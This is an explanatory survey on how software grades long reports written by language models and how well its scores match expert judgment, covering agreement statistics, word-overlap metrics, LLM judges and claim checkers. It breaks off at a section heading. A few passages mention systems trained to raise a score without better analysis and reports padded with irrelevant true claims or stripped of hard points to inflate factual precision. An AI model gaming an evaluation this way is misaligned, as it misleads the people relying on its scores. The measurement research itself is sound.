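# Automatic evaluation of long analyses written by language models, and how well it matches human judgment

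## What is being scored, and what agreement with people means

Automatic evaluation of long-form analyses means using software to grade long explanatory texts written by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models now produce research reports, legal memos and literature surveys on request. A long-form analysis is a text of roughly a thousand words or more that answers a question by gathering, weighing and explaining material. If the system also searches for sources and cites them, the text is called a deep research report.

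People can grade these texts, but slowly. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, put 413 business questions to six models and had experts grade the answers, which averaged about 7,500 words. Grading the six answers to one question took around five hours, and the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours. Few developers can do that for every new version of a model, so software does much of the grading. Testing how far a software score can stand in for an expert's is called meta-evaluation. Usually, researchers collect human verdicts on some texts and compare them with the software's.

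### Why long analyses are hard to grade

Arnal and colleagues note that a strategy question has no single perfect answer, although practitioners can recognise an answer that meets their profession's standard. So a grader with one good answer can't mark another down merely for being different.

Quality also has several dimensions. A report can be thorough but badly organised, or clear but cite sources that don't support it. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) derives seven dimensions, 25 subdimensions and 101 items to check from 80 existing standards for reports. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that even the result of a case is a poor guide to the quality of a legal brief, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law favours its side.

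A serious fault can be confined to one sentence among thousands of words. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers by changing a number or a statement. One type of edit turned a claim that the training and test data did not overlap into a claim that they were the same data, which would make the results close to worthless. Two models acting as peer reviewers, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check. Both models are old, and current ones may do much better, but the task is inherently difficult because the rest of the paper reads as well as it did before the edit.

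Automatic judges can also overrate an answer because it is long. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), whose texts average over 9,000 tokens (word fragments), describes a chemistry answer of about 12,000 tokens with only a few sentences on what the user had asked. The model Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

### Four families of evaluator

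Reference-based metrics compare a text with one or more reference answers. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that the two share, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a paraphrase can still score well. Oliva, Correia and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (2025) that most of these metrics were built for particular tasks, such as translation and summarisation. A metric that works well on one task may not work well on another.

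Claim and citation checks break a text into individual statements and test each against a source. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) uses two common scores of this kind. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that at least partly support the claim they are attached to. A report can score well on both without answering the question.

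An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score, compare or check another model's output. In holistic judging, it gives one overall score or preference without a list of criteria.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often specific to one question and often weighted, and the grader usually marks each criterion met or not met. Rubrics are useful because one overall score can easily hide a critical error, as Peng, Qi and colleagues argue in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). However, *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, warns that rubrics do not catch every fundamental error.

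In practice the families overlap. In DEER, an LLM judge applies the rubric items, a separate module extracts claims and checks them against sources, and a formula combines the results. There is therefore often no need to choose between an LLM judge and a rubric, since the judge uses the rubric to grade.

### Judging one text, two texts or several

In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one text and gives it a mark. In pairwise comparison, it reads two texts that answer the same question and picks the better one. In listwise ranking, it puts three or more in order. Researchers compare judges that used different formats by converting marks and rankings into pairwise preferences. A preference can't be converted back into marks, because it doesn't show whether either text is good.

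Yang and colleagues trace the case for comparison to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they give one an absolute value. Comparison requires more judgments (six reports make 15 pairs) and adds a source of error, because some LLM judges favour a text because it comes first or second. To guard against this, researchers usually run every pair in both orders. Chen and colleagues average the two results, while other researchers record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

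### Measures of agreement

A review of medical uses, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), lists nine measures commonly used to compare LLM judges with people. They assess different things and can rank the same two judges differently.

Pairwise accuracy is the easiest to read. Take all pairs of texts that answer the same question. Let C be the number of pairs that people and the evaluator put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders, H the pairs that only the people score as equal, M the pairs that only the evaluator scores as equal, and B the pairs that both score as equal. Then

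pairwise accuracy = (C + B) / (C + D + H + M + B)

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the evaluator and people agree, and a tie counts as agreement only if both call the pair a tie. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) proposed this version for machine translation, and Chen and colleagues apply the same rule to long texts. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average if there were no ties, and a third if a tie were one of three equally likely guesses. Evaluators with finely graded scores almost never produce a tie, so they get almost every pair that people tied wrong unless the researcher sets a threshold below which two scores count as equal.

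An agreement figure is hard to interpret without its tie rule, because the choice of rule can affect the figure more than anything else does. Hwang and colleagues report that their experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs under the strict rule and 82.9% with half credit wherever only one expert saw a tie. The higher figure seems to rest on a more generous rule than the one they describe, since half credit on every remaining pair would bring agreement to only 77.5%.

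Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts that match, and p_e is the share that would match by chance if each side assigned its labels at its usual rates without looking at the texts. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. The healthcare review cites a case with 0.80 raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, which implies chance agreement of about 0.51. The gap between raw agreement and kappa is much wider when nearly all the labels are the same. If people find 95 of 100 criteria met and a judge marks all 100 met, raw agreement is 95% and kappa is zero.

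For numerical scores, researchers mostly use correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how close the paired scores x and y lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It takes no account of level, so a judge that adds two points to every human score has a perfect r of 1. That matters if anyone intends to use the scores as they stand. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of 54 LLM judges, 36 correlated with human scores at 0.80 or better, but only 27 also reached human-like agreement by kappa. Pearson's r is also sensitive to outliers. Deutsch and colleagues added one extreme point to a noisy set of scores and got a Pearson correlation of 0.99, where Kendall's measure gave 0.82.

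Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. Without ties it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

with d the difference between a text's two ranks and n the number of texts. It shows whether the evaluator puts texts in the human order, whatever the spacing between them.

Kendall's tau-b also concerns order, but it counts pairs:

τ-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + H)(C + D + M))

When there are no ties, a tau-b of 0.6 means that the evaluator and people order 80% of pairs the same way and 20% the opposite way. Ties can make tau-b misleading, as an example from Deutsch and colleagues shows. People score six texts 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, which is right on 14 of the 15 pairs. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which separates six pairs that people scored as equal. Their tau-b values are almost identical, at 0.78 and 0.77, while their pairwise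 accuracies are 0.93 and 0.60. If an evaluator gives every text on a question the same score, tau-b is undefined for that question and researchers in practice drop it from the average, so tying all the texts on hard questions can raise the reported figure.

Single criteria need measures for yes-or-no labels. Balanced accuracy is

½ × (share of met criteria judged met + share of unmet criteria judged unmet)

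and it sits at 0.5 for a judge that marks everything met, however many criteria really are. Macro-F1 first computes an F1 score for each label:

F1 = 2 × correct uses / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet". A high macro-F1 means the judge finds most of the cases that belong under each label and seldom applies either label wrongly. Unlike balanced accuracy, it depends on the mix of labels in the test set.

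*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice can matter. Two judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 model responses, of which 83 contained one. The kappas in the table follow from the published counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 76% | 57% |
| Clean responses passed | 85% | 92% |
| Plain accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
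| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because it shrinks real differences between systems' rubric scores less. If one system truly meets ten percentage points more criteria than another, a judge with the same error rates on both will report that gap multiplied by (2 × balanced accuracy − 1), which is about six points for judge A and five for judge B. They also reject kappa, arguing that it measures consistency between raters when the goal is accuracy against the truth. That argument depends on accurate truth labels, and for long analyses the labels come from people who often disagree. Researchers haven't settled on one measure. Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, and *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for deep research systems, reports macro-F1, so their figures are not directly comparable.

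### Agreement on systems and agreement on texts

Any of these measures can apply at two levels. System-level agreement is how well an evaluator's ranking of systems, averaged over many questions, matches the human ranking. Instance-level agreement is how well its verdicts on individual texts match human verdicts on the same texts. They can come apart completely. Suppose people and a metric both score two systems on four questions:

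| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, system A | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| People, system B | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7.0 |
| Metric, system A | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Metric, system B | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7.0 |

People and the metric both rank A first and give each system the same average score, so system-level agreement is perfect. But people prefer A on questions 1 and 3 and B on questions 2 and 4, while the metric prefers the opposite system on each question. Pairwise accuracy on single questions is therefore zero, and the Pearson correlation across all eight texts is −0.93. The system-level result hides this disagreement because averaging removes the information about which system won on each question.

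The formulas differ only in when the averaging happens. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets them side by side:

instance-level = average over questions of corr(human scores, metric scores)

system-level = corr(human system averages, metric system averages)

where corr is any of the correlations above. Some studies instead pool all texts into one correlation, which mixes differences between questions with differences between answers.

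Real evaluators are rarely as extreme as the one in the table, but milder versions are common. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that in machine translation, BLEU correlated with human scores above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single segments. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) includes a more extreme case from search, a baseline that starts from a batch of human judgments and labels every remaining document irrelevant. Its labels agreed with people's less than would be expected by chance (−0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa), but its ranking of search systems still correlated with the human ranking at 0.70.

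Current models show the same gap on short texts. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had voted on. Each request and its two answers came to at most 6,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30 with the votes, but its ranking of the nine systems had a tau-b of 0.89 with the voters' ranking, meaning that it put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and got 21 of the 36 right, where guessing would get about 18. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 had kappas between 0.20 and 0.27 and tau-b values between 0.67 and 0.89. Some of the low kappa is probably an artefact of having only one user's vote per pair and of leaving out human ties while keeping the judges' ties. The pattern still makes sense, because random errors cancel in an average over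 many questions but a consistent preference for one system's answers does not.

For deep research reports, Hwang and colleagues found a tau-b of 0.40 at system level and 0.25 at instance level, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The system-level figure is based on six systems and rose to 0.70 when they left out one of them, Elicit, so a single system-level correlation from so small a sample deserves some suspicion.

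Which level matters depends on the use. A buyer choosing between two research tools needs system-level agreement. An editor checking whether a particular memo is sound needs instance-level agreement, as does a developer using the scores to reward individual outputs in training.

### How researchers test an evaluator

Neither level settles whether the human verdicts themselves track quality. Yang and colleagues argue that no neutral standard exists, because every grading method is itself a definition of quality and can't also referee between definitions. Researchers have to come at the problem indirectly, and their designs support different conclusions:

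- Correlation studies and judge benchmarks set an evaluator's scores beside human scores for the same texts. They show how well it can replace those raters on that set of systems. Hwang and colleagues found that agreement rises when the systems differ more in quality, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. High correlation also leaves open whether people and the judge find the same texts hard to grade, a gap that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) tries to fill.
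- Studies of the raters have several people grade the same text. The resulting inter-rater agreement gives a realistic yardstick for software. It can't prove that the raters are right, since they may all be responding to the same surface features.
- Rubric experiments keep the texts and the judge fixed and change the criteria, for instance by adding them step by step, as Han and colleagues did for DEER. Any change in agreement with people is then attributable to the rubric.
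- Single-criterion tests give a judge one text and one criterion and compare its answer with a human label. They isolate the ability to find and check evidence in a long document. Whether the criteria add up to a good report is a separate matter.
- Experiments with a known quality order start from texts that the researchers made better or worse on purpose. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal work at three quality levels, then checked which grading method recovered the order. This avoids using either method as the standard. The weakness, according to *SoK*, is that prompting moved all dimensions of quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they treat.
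- Manipulation experiments change something that should not affect the grade, such as the order in which two texts appear, or train a system to raise its score. They reveal whether the score can go up while the analysis gets no better, which a high correlation on ordinary texts can't rule out.

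## Correlation studies of word-overlap, embedding and claim-checking scores

The automatic evaluators that need the least computation compare a text with a reference answer. Some are more than twenty years old, but researchers still rely on them. The organisers of LongEval, a competition that includes scientific question answering, made ROUGE and BERTScore their main measures of answer quality, as *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes. How well such scores agree with human judgment varies greatly between studies, and what the scores compute explains most of the variation.

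### How BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore work

BLEU began as a metric for machine translation. It measures how much of the candidate (the text under evaluation) also appears in the reference:

1. List every word in the candidate, then every run of two, three and four consecutive words.
2. For each of the four lengths, calculate the share of runs that also occur in the reference. A run counts only as often as it occurs there, so repeating a matching phrase earns nothing.
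3. Take the geometric mean of the four shares.
4. If the candidate is shorter than the reference, reduce the result. Otherwise a system could score well by writing a few safe words.

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The p's are the four shares. BP, the brevity penalty, is e^(1 − r/c) when the candidate (length c) is shorter than the reference (length r), and 1 otherwise.

ROUGE is a family of scores that began with summaries. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared words and shared word pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, then

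recall = L / r, precision = L / c, F1 = 2L / (r + c)

BERTScore drops the requirement that words match exactly. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, used a language model called BERT to turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its context. Two tokens with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures this. The score then takes three steps:

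1. For each reference token, find the most similar candidate token. The average of these similarities is recall.
2. For each candidate token, find the most similar reference token. The average is precision.
3. Combine the two as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Word-overlap scores can rank a sentence that reverses the reference's conclusion above a fair paraphrase. Suppose the reference is "The drug did not reduce deaths in the trial." The candidate "The drug did reduce deaths in the trial" would score higher than "Patients given the drug died just as often" because it drops only the word "not", while the paraphrase shares few words with the reference.

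| | Reversed conclusion | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Two-word runs | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Three-word runs | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Four-word runs | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| BLEU | 0.61 | 0 |
| Longest common sequence | 8 words | 2 words |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.94 | 0.24 |

The wrong sentence scores much higher on both. Many BLEU programs add a small correction so that one zero doesn't make the whole score zero, but the order stays the same. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example in their 2020 slides, where the reference is "The weather is cold today" and BLEU gives a sentence about sunny weather a higher score than "It is freezing today".

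BERTScore should handle the paraphrase better, because "died" is close in meaning to "deaths". It does much less to penalize the reversed conclusion, because every word of the reference except "not" has an almost perfect match in that sentence. If those eight matches had a similarity of 0.97 and the best match for "not" had 0.60, recall would still be 0.93. Oliva and colleagues list as a known weakness that embeddings can represent two sentences as similar even though a negation gives them opposite meanings.

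BERTScore also has practical problems with long texts. BERT itself reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so users have to cut or split longer reports. BERTScore values tend to be close together. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for story generation, average BERTScores for 32 system configurations ranged from 8.02 to 9.08 on a ten-point scale, while a panel of three LLM judges gave the same configurations scores from 3.30 to 9.39. BERTScore can still rank systems well within a narrow range, but a single score is hard to interpret.

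### Long answers with no fixed wording

Two earlier studies, both using systems that are now obsolete, raised doubts about these metrics for long answers. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, found that trivial responses, such as a copy of the question, could score about as well on ROUGE-L as a real answer. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, asked experts to choose between pairs of long answers and found no automatic metric that predicted their choices.

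The problem remains with newer models. *RECOM* (2026) scored five models' answers to 11,528 Reddit posts by their word overlap with people's replies. Average ROUGE-1 was between 0.22 and 0.25 when answers were paired with replies to the same post, and between 0.13 and 0.17 when they were paired at random. Random pairings therefore scored more than half as high as real ones, presumably because any two English texts share a lot of common words.

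The most relevant test for long-form analysis is EuroExec, the set of business questions with answers of about 7,500 words. For 32 of the questions, Arnal and colleagues had expert-written answers to use as references. They computed BLEU and ROUGE-Lsum, a version of ROUGE-L that works sentence by sentence, and compared the results with the experts' average rubric scores. On single answers, BLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.27 with the experts and ROUGE-Lsum 0.37. The averages by model were as follows:

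| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (1–5) | 4.15 | 3.78 | 3.68 | 3.57 | 3.30 | 3.10 |
| ROUGE-Lsum | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| BLEU (0–100) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Arnal and colleagues rightly conclude that the metrics don't recover the experts' ranking, although each metric puts 10 of the 15 pairs of models in the experts' order on these rounded averages. Five of those 10 pairs involve Mistral Large, which came last on everything. Among the other five models, each metric gets only 5 of 10 pairs right and ties or reverses the rest. Some of the disagreement may be due to the small sample, since Arnal and colleagues estimate that even expert scores need about 100 questions to separate neighbouring models reliably.

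Bad references are unlikely to explain why similarity to the human answers was a poor indicator of quality. Experts grading blind preferred the human answers to all six models' answers in 74% of rankings.

### LLM judges on the same kinds of text

Arnal and colleagues also gave the full set of 413 questions to an LLM judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro. The judge used the same three instruments as the experts: a plain ranking of the six answers, a rubric of five general qualities scored from 1 to 5, and a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements specific to the question. The figures below are Kendall correlations between rankings.

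| | Plain ranking | General rubric | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Judge with one expert | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Judge with the experts' average | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The judge did much better than word overlap, which had Kendall correlations of 0.21 (BLEU) and 0.29 (ROUGE-Lsum), though on the smaller set of questions. It also ranked all six models in the same order as the experts. The choice of instrument barely affected the judge's agreement with the experts' average. It had more effect on the experts' agreement with each other, which was highest when they had a checklist.

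Arnal and colleagues argue that the judge's high correlation in the table doesn't show that it is better than an expert. They call the correlation an artefact, because the judge exaggerated the differences between models. Its average rubric scores ran from 2.72 to 4.54, while the experts' ran from 3.04 to 4.14. This explanation seems incomplete, because Kendall's measure depends only on order and stretching the scale can't raise it by itself. A more likely reason is that the judge is more consistent. If it ranks the models in roughly the same order on every question, it will agree fairly well with a typical expert, whose rankings contain a lot of individual noise. It could still miss the questions on which a weaker model gave the better answer. The result also comes from only one judge.

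The judge's absolute scores are less reliable than its rankings. It marked 27.2% of the checklist requirements as met in Mistral Large's answers, while the experts marked 37.8%. For Fable 5, the figures were 61.0% and 61.9%. Applying a fixed pass threshold to the judge's scores would therefore be too hard on the weaker models.

Judges don't always beat text similarity so clearly. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, collected 500 difficult medical questions, for each of which experts had written out the correct reasoning step by step. Twelve models explained their answers, usually in far fewer words than a report would need. The correlations with expert scores, across metrics and models, were:

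| Evaluator | Pearson correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Text similarity (BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BLEURT, BERTScore) | −0.17 to 0.45 |
| LLM judge without the expert reasoning | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| LLM judge with the expert reasoning | 0.68 to 0.87 |

Without the reference, the judge scored the models far too high and barely separated them. Its averages ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, while the experts' ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. It probably gave high scores to fluent explanations with a wrong step in the middle.

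Part of the large jump to 0.68 and above may come from the study's design. In its worked example, a model attributes a patient's pneumonia to the wrong bacterium and still scores 2/3, because its explanation contains two of the three steps that the experts had written down. If the experts graded the same way, the judge with the reference was doing the same matching task as the experts, while the judge without it had to apply its own standard of good reasoning. Matching steps is a sensible standard for medical questions with an agreed answer, but it would work less well for an open-ended report, where a good argument may use steps that the reference doesn't contain.

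The judges also needed a minimum level of ability. Seven mid-sized and large models gave the same explanations average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, gave them averages between 0.70 and 0.89. All of these judges are now old, so the gap matters mainly as a warning against saving money by using a weaker judge.

### When word overlap works

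Two studies report much better results for word overlap, and in both of them good answers have little freedom in their wording.

*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) asked models about local facts from Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. The reference answers average 20 to 30 characters and are mostly names. If the reference is "Karel Kryl", the name of a Czech singer, a correct answer nearly has to contain those two words. On the text questions, the system-level correlation with human judgments of correctness was 0.73 for BLEU, 0.83 for ROUGE-L, 0.82 for BERTScore and 0.95 for LLaMA 3.3 70B as a judge. Word overlap was useful here because correct answers mostly share the reference's wording, which a good 7,500-word strategy memo need not do.

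Word-overlap scores can also correlate well with human grades on longer analyses. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) studied solutions to German law exams, in which a student works through a fictional case. Blind reviewers graded 45 solutions, three reviewers to each. METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also matches synonyms and word stems, had a correlation of about 0.72 with their average grade, slightly below the 0.76 for GPT-5.4-mini, an LLM judge given the reference solution and a ten-part rubric. For model-written solutions, the correlation with this judge's scores was 0.69 for ROUGE, 0.58 for BLEU and only 0.28 for a score based on sentence embeddings.

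Nagl and colleagues attribute this to the exam's rigid template. For each legal issue, the student names the rule, defines its elements, applies them to the facts and states the result. Strong solutions therefore cite the same statutes and share many stock phrases, while a solution that misses an issue also lacks the related vocabulary. Nagl and colleagues also checked whether the LLM judge was simply rewarding similarity to the reference, and found that it graded high-overlap solutions slightly lower than the human reviewers did.

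These results complicate the usual advice to replace word-overlap scores with embedding scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, states that BERTScore correlates better with human judgments than BLEU and ROUGE, especially for paraphrases. That may well be true when the exact wording doesn't matter, but in a German law exam it carries information, such as a statute number, that a general measure of meaning can miss.

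### Why the correlations differ so much

Freedom of wording is one reason, and it usually grows with length, because a longer answer involves more choices about what to include and in what order. The spread of quality in the sample matters too. Suppose a metric equals the human score plus random noise. Then

r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_n²)

where σ_q is the standard deviation of the human scores and σ_n that of the noise. If both are 2 points, r is 0.71. If the texts are more alike in quality, so that σ_q falls to 1 point, the same metric with the same noise has an r of 0.45.

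A direct comparison between EuroExec and BenGER is somewhat unfair because the six EuroExec models were all leading commercial systems, while the BenGER sample mixed models of very different strength with solutions by law students, some working alone and some with AI help. Oliva and colleagues cite earlier research with the same pattern, in which word-overlap metrics identified poor systems but were unreliable for telling medium quality from high quality. As models improve, overlap scores should become less useful for comparing the best of them.

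*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports an extreme case from ancient Greek medical texts. Experts rated three translations between 95.7 and 97.9 out of 100, but the translations' BLEU scores were between 9.1% and 17.6% because they used different words from the reference translation. If near-perfect translations of the same passage can overlap this little, low overlap between two reports is not evidence that either is flawed.

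The remaining reason is the level of aggregation. In CUS-QA, ROUGE-L's correlation was 0.83 for systems but 0.48 for single answers, and the judge's fell from 0.95 to 0.79. Only a handful of models took part, and the measures differ slightly because each single answer is either correct or not. In BenGER, BERTScore's correlation with the LLM judge's scores was 0.83 for the ranking of 12 systems but 0.48 for single solutions. On a separate set of 581 published exams, the system-level correlation was 0.97.

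In the medical study, BERTScore gave its highest average to Med42-70B, the model that the experts placed last of the twelve. Each average covered 500 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the error. The model's answers probably resembled the references in some aspects of style but not in reasoning. Anyone who wants to rank systems with BLEU or BERTScore would therefore need to check the metric against human scores on the same task and with systems of similar quality, which requires much of the human scoring that the metric was meant to avoid.

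### Checking claims one by one

A claim check needs no reference answer. FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern with short biographies. A language model splits the biography into "atomic" facts, such as a date of birth or a job, and the program then looks for support for each one in Wikipedia. The score is a simple share:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims checked

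A research report is harder to check, since no single encyclopedia covers its subject and many of its sentences make sense only in context. Writers also don't repeat a citation after every sentence, so a program that checks only sentences with their own citation will skip much of the text.

Han and colleagues tackle the missing citations by sorting claims into six types. Type A has its own citation. Types B and C have none, but depend on a source cited earlier, in the same paragraph or a previous one. Types D to F are statements about the report's structure, its own internal points and claims with no recoverable source, and the program doesn't check these. For a claim in sentence s, the set of sources to check is

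V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(k₁) ∪ C(k₂) ∪ …

where C(s) contains the citations in the sentence itself and k₁, k₂ and so on are the earlier sentences on which it depends. Suppose a report cites a source for solar cells with an efficiency above 45%, and the next sentence credits the layering of different materials. The program checks the second sentence against the first one's source. If it links a sentence to the wrong source, it will normally find no support there, so the mistake tends to make a sound claim look unsupported and seldom lets a false one through.

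Citation recall and citation precision, defined in the previous section, summarise such checks for a whole report. For example, a report might make four claims. The first cites two sources, one that fully supports it and one that is irrelevant. The second cites one source that supports half of it. The third cites one source that fully supports it, and the fourth cites nothing. Recall is 2/4, because citations fully support only two of the claims. Precision is 3/4, because three of the four citations give at least partial support.

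The LongEval organisers define "citation precision" differently, as the share of cited documents that appear in a prepared list of relevant ones. This measure doesn't test whether a document supports the sentence that cites it, so a system isn't penalised for attaching a relevant paper to the wrong claim. It also counts a good source as an error if the organisers didn't list it.

### How often claim checkers are right

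*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested claim checkers on 621 expert-labelled sentences from 15 deep research reports in five fields. A sentence counts as supported only if every part of it is supported. All the checkers in the table used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. Recall is the share of supported sentences that the checker accepted, and precision is the share of accepted sentences that were supported.

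| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% |

The first four derive from the FActScore approach and search the web for evidence. Roughly 60% of the test sentences are supported, going by the published label counts, so a program that accepted every sentence would have scored higher than all four. The tools reject many supported sentences, as the recall column shows, because they mostly compare a claim with short snippets from search results, and a claim that sums up a whole paper rarely appears in a snippet.

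Huang and colleagues turned GPT-Researcher, a research agent, into a checker. It has the opposite fault and accepts almost anything on the right topic. Their own program, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, finds documents and then asks detailed follow-up questions about each one. Its accuracy rose to 87.2% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1.

There is reason to discount that success a little, because DeepFact-Eval helped shape the labels later used to grade it. Experts gave the initial verdicts, then reviewed them in three rounds, considering an AI checker's arguments wherever it disagreed with a verdict. In two of those rounds, the checker was a version of DeepFact-Eval. On two older datasets of shorter claims, whose labels it had not influenced, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time. That is still good, and many of the disagreements Huang and colleagues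 examined seemed to come from faults in the labels.

The researchers had good reason to revise the labels. Some sentences had known answers, mostly because the researchers had inserted an error into a real sentence. Specialists with a PhD-level background, working alone on reports in their own fields, judged only 60.8% of these correctly. After the review rounds, 90.9% were labeled correctly. Low agreement between a claim checker and a single unaided expert is therefore weak evidence against the checker.

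Cost is also an obstacle. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost about $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with 200 claims would cost about $230. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim, with an accuracy of 76.3%.

### What claim checks miss

Even a perfect claim checker would measure only part of a report's quality. For example, a memo on whether a hospital should adopt a new drug might correctly cite a trial in which the drug lowered blood pressure, but leave out a larger trial in which patients on the drug had more strokes, and conclude that the hospital should adopt the drug to prevent strokes. The checker would pass the claim about blood pressure. It would miss the omitted trial because it checks only what the memo says. It may well skip the conclusion too, since that is the memo's own inference and has no citation.

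Omissions are a serious gap because they are so common. On EuroExec, the experts found that even the best model, Fable 5, met only 61.9% of the requirements that the question writers had set, and much of the shortfall came from omissions. A report can also raise its factual precision by leaving out every difficult or uncertain point, which would make it worse for most readers.

A claim checker can catch some weak inferences. If a sentence overstates what a study found, or presents a correlation as a cause, comparing it with the source can expose the error. Errors in the reasoning that connects sentences are much harder to catch, because each premise may be true. For example, Nagl and colleagues describe law exam solutions that follow the proper method throughout but apply the wrong legal rules to the case. A checker could confirm every statement about those rules and give the solution a high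 score.

True but irrelevant claims raise a report's factual precision, the share of its claims that have support. If 36 of a report's 40 claims have support, its precision is 90%. Adding 20 accurate background claims that nobody needed raises it to 93%, though the four unsupported claims remain and the reader has more text to search to find them. Nagl and colleagues found similar padding among the strongest models. Some of these models' solutions ran to over 2,000 words but earned at most half marks for applying the law to the facts and for depth.

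A citation check also doesn't assess the quality of the source. Huang and colleagues point out that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and a claim that repeats it faithfully will still pass. Checking claims against the wider literature, as DeepFact-Eval does, helps with this but not with relevance or completeness. Those depend on the question, so a grader needs a description of what a good answer to it should contain.

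## Benchmarks that compare LLM judges with experts on long texts

Chen and colleagues call holistic judging the most common way to use an LLM judge, and it takes little work to set up. Its agreement with experts on long texts is less clear, with published figures ranging from below 50% to 86%. The figures vary partly because the judges differ and partly because researchers count ties, choose texts and help the judge in different ways.

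### From prompt to score

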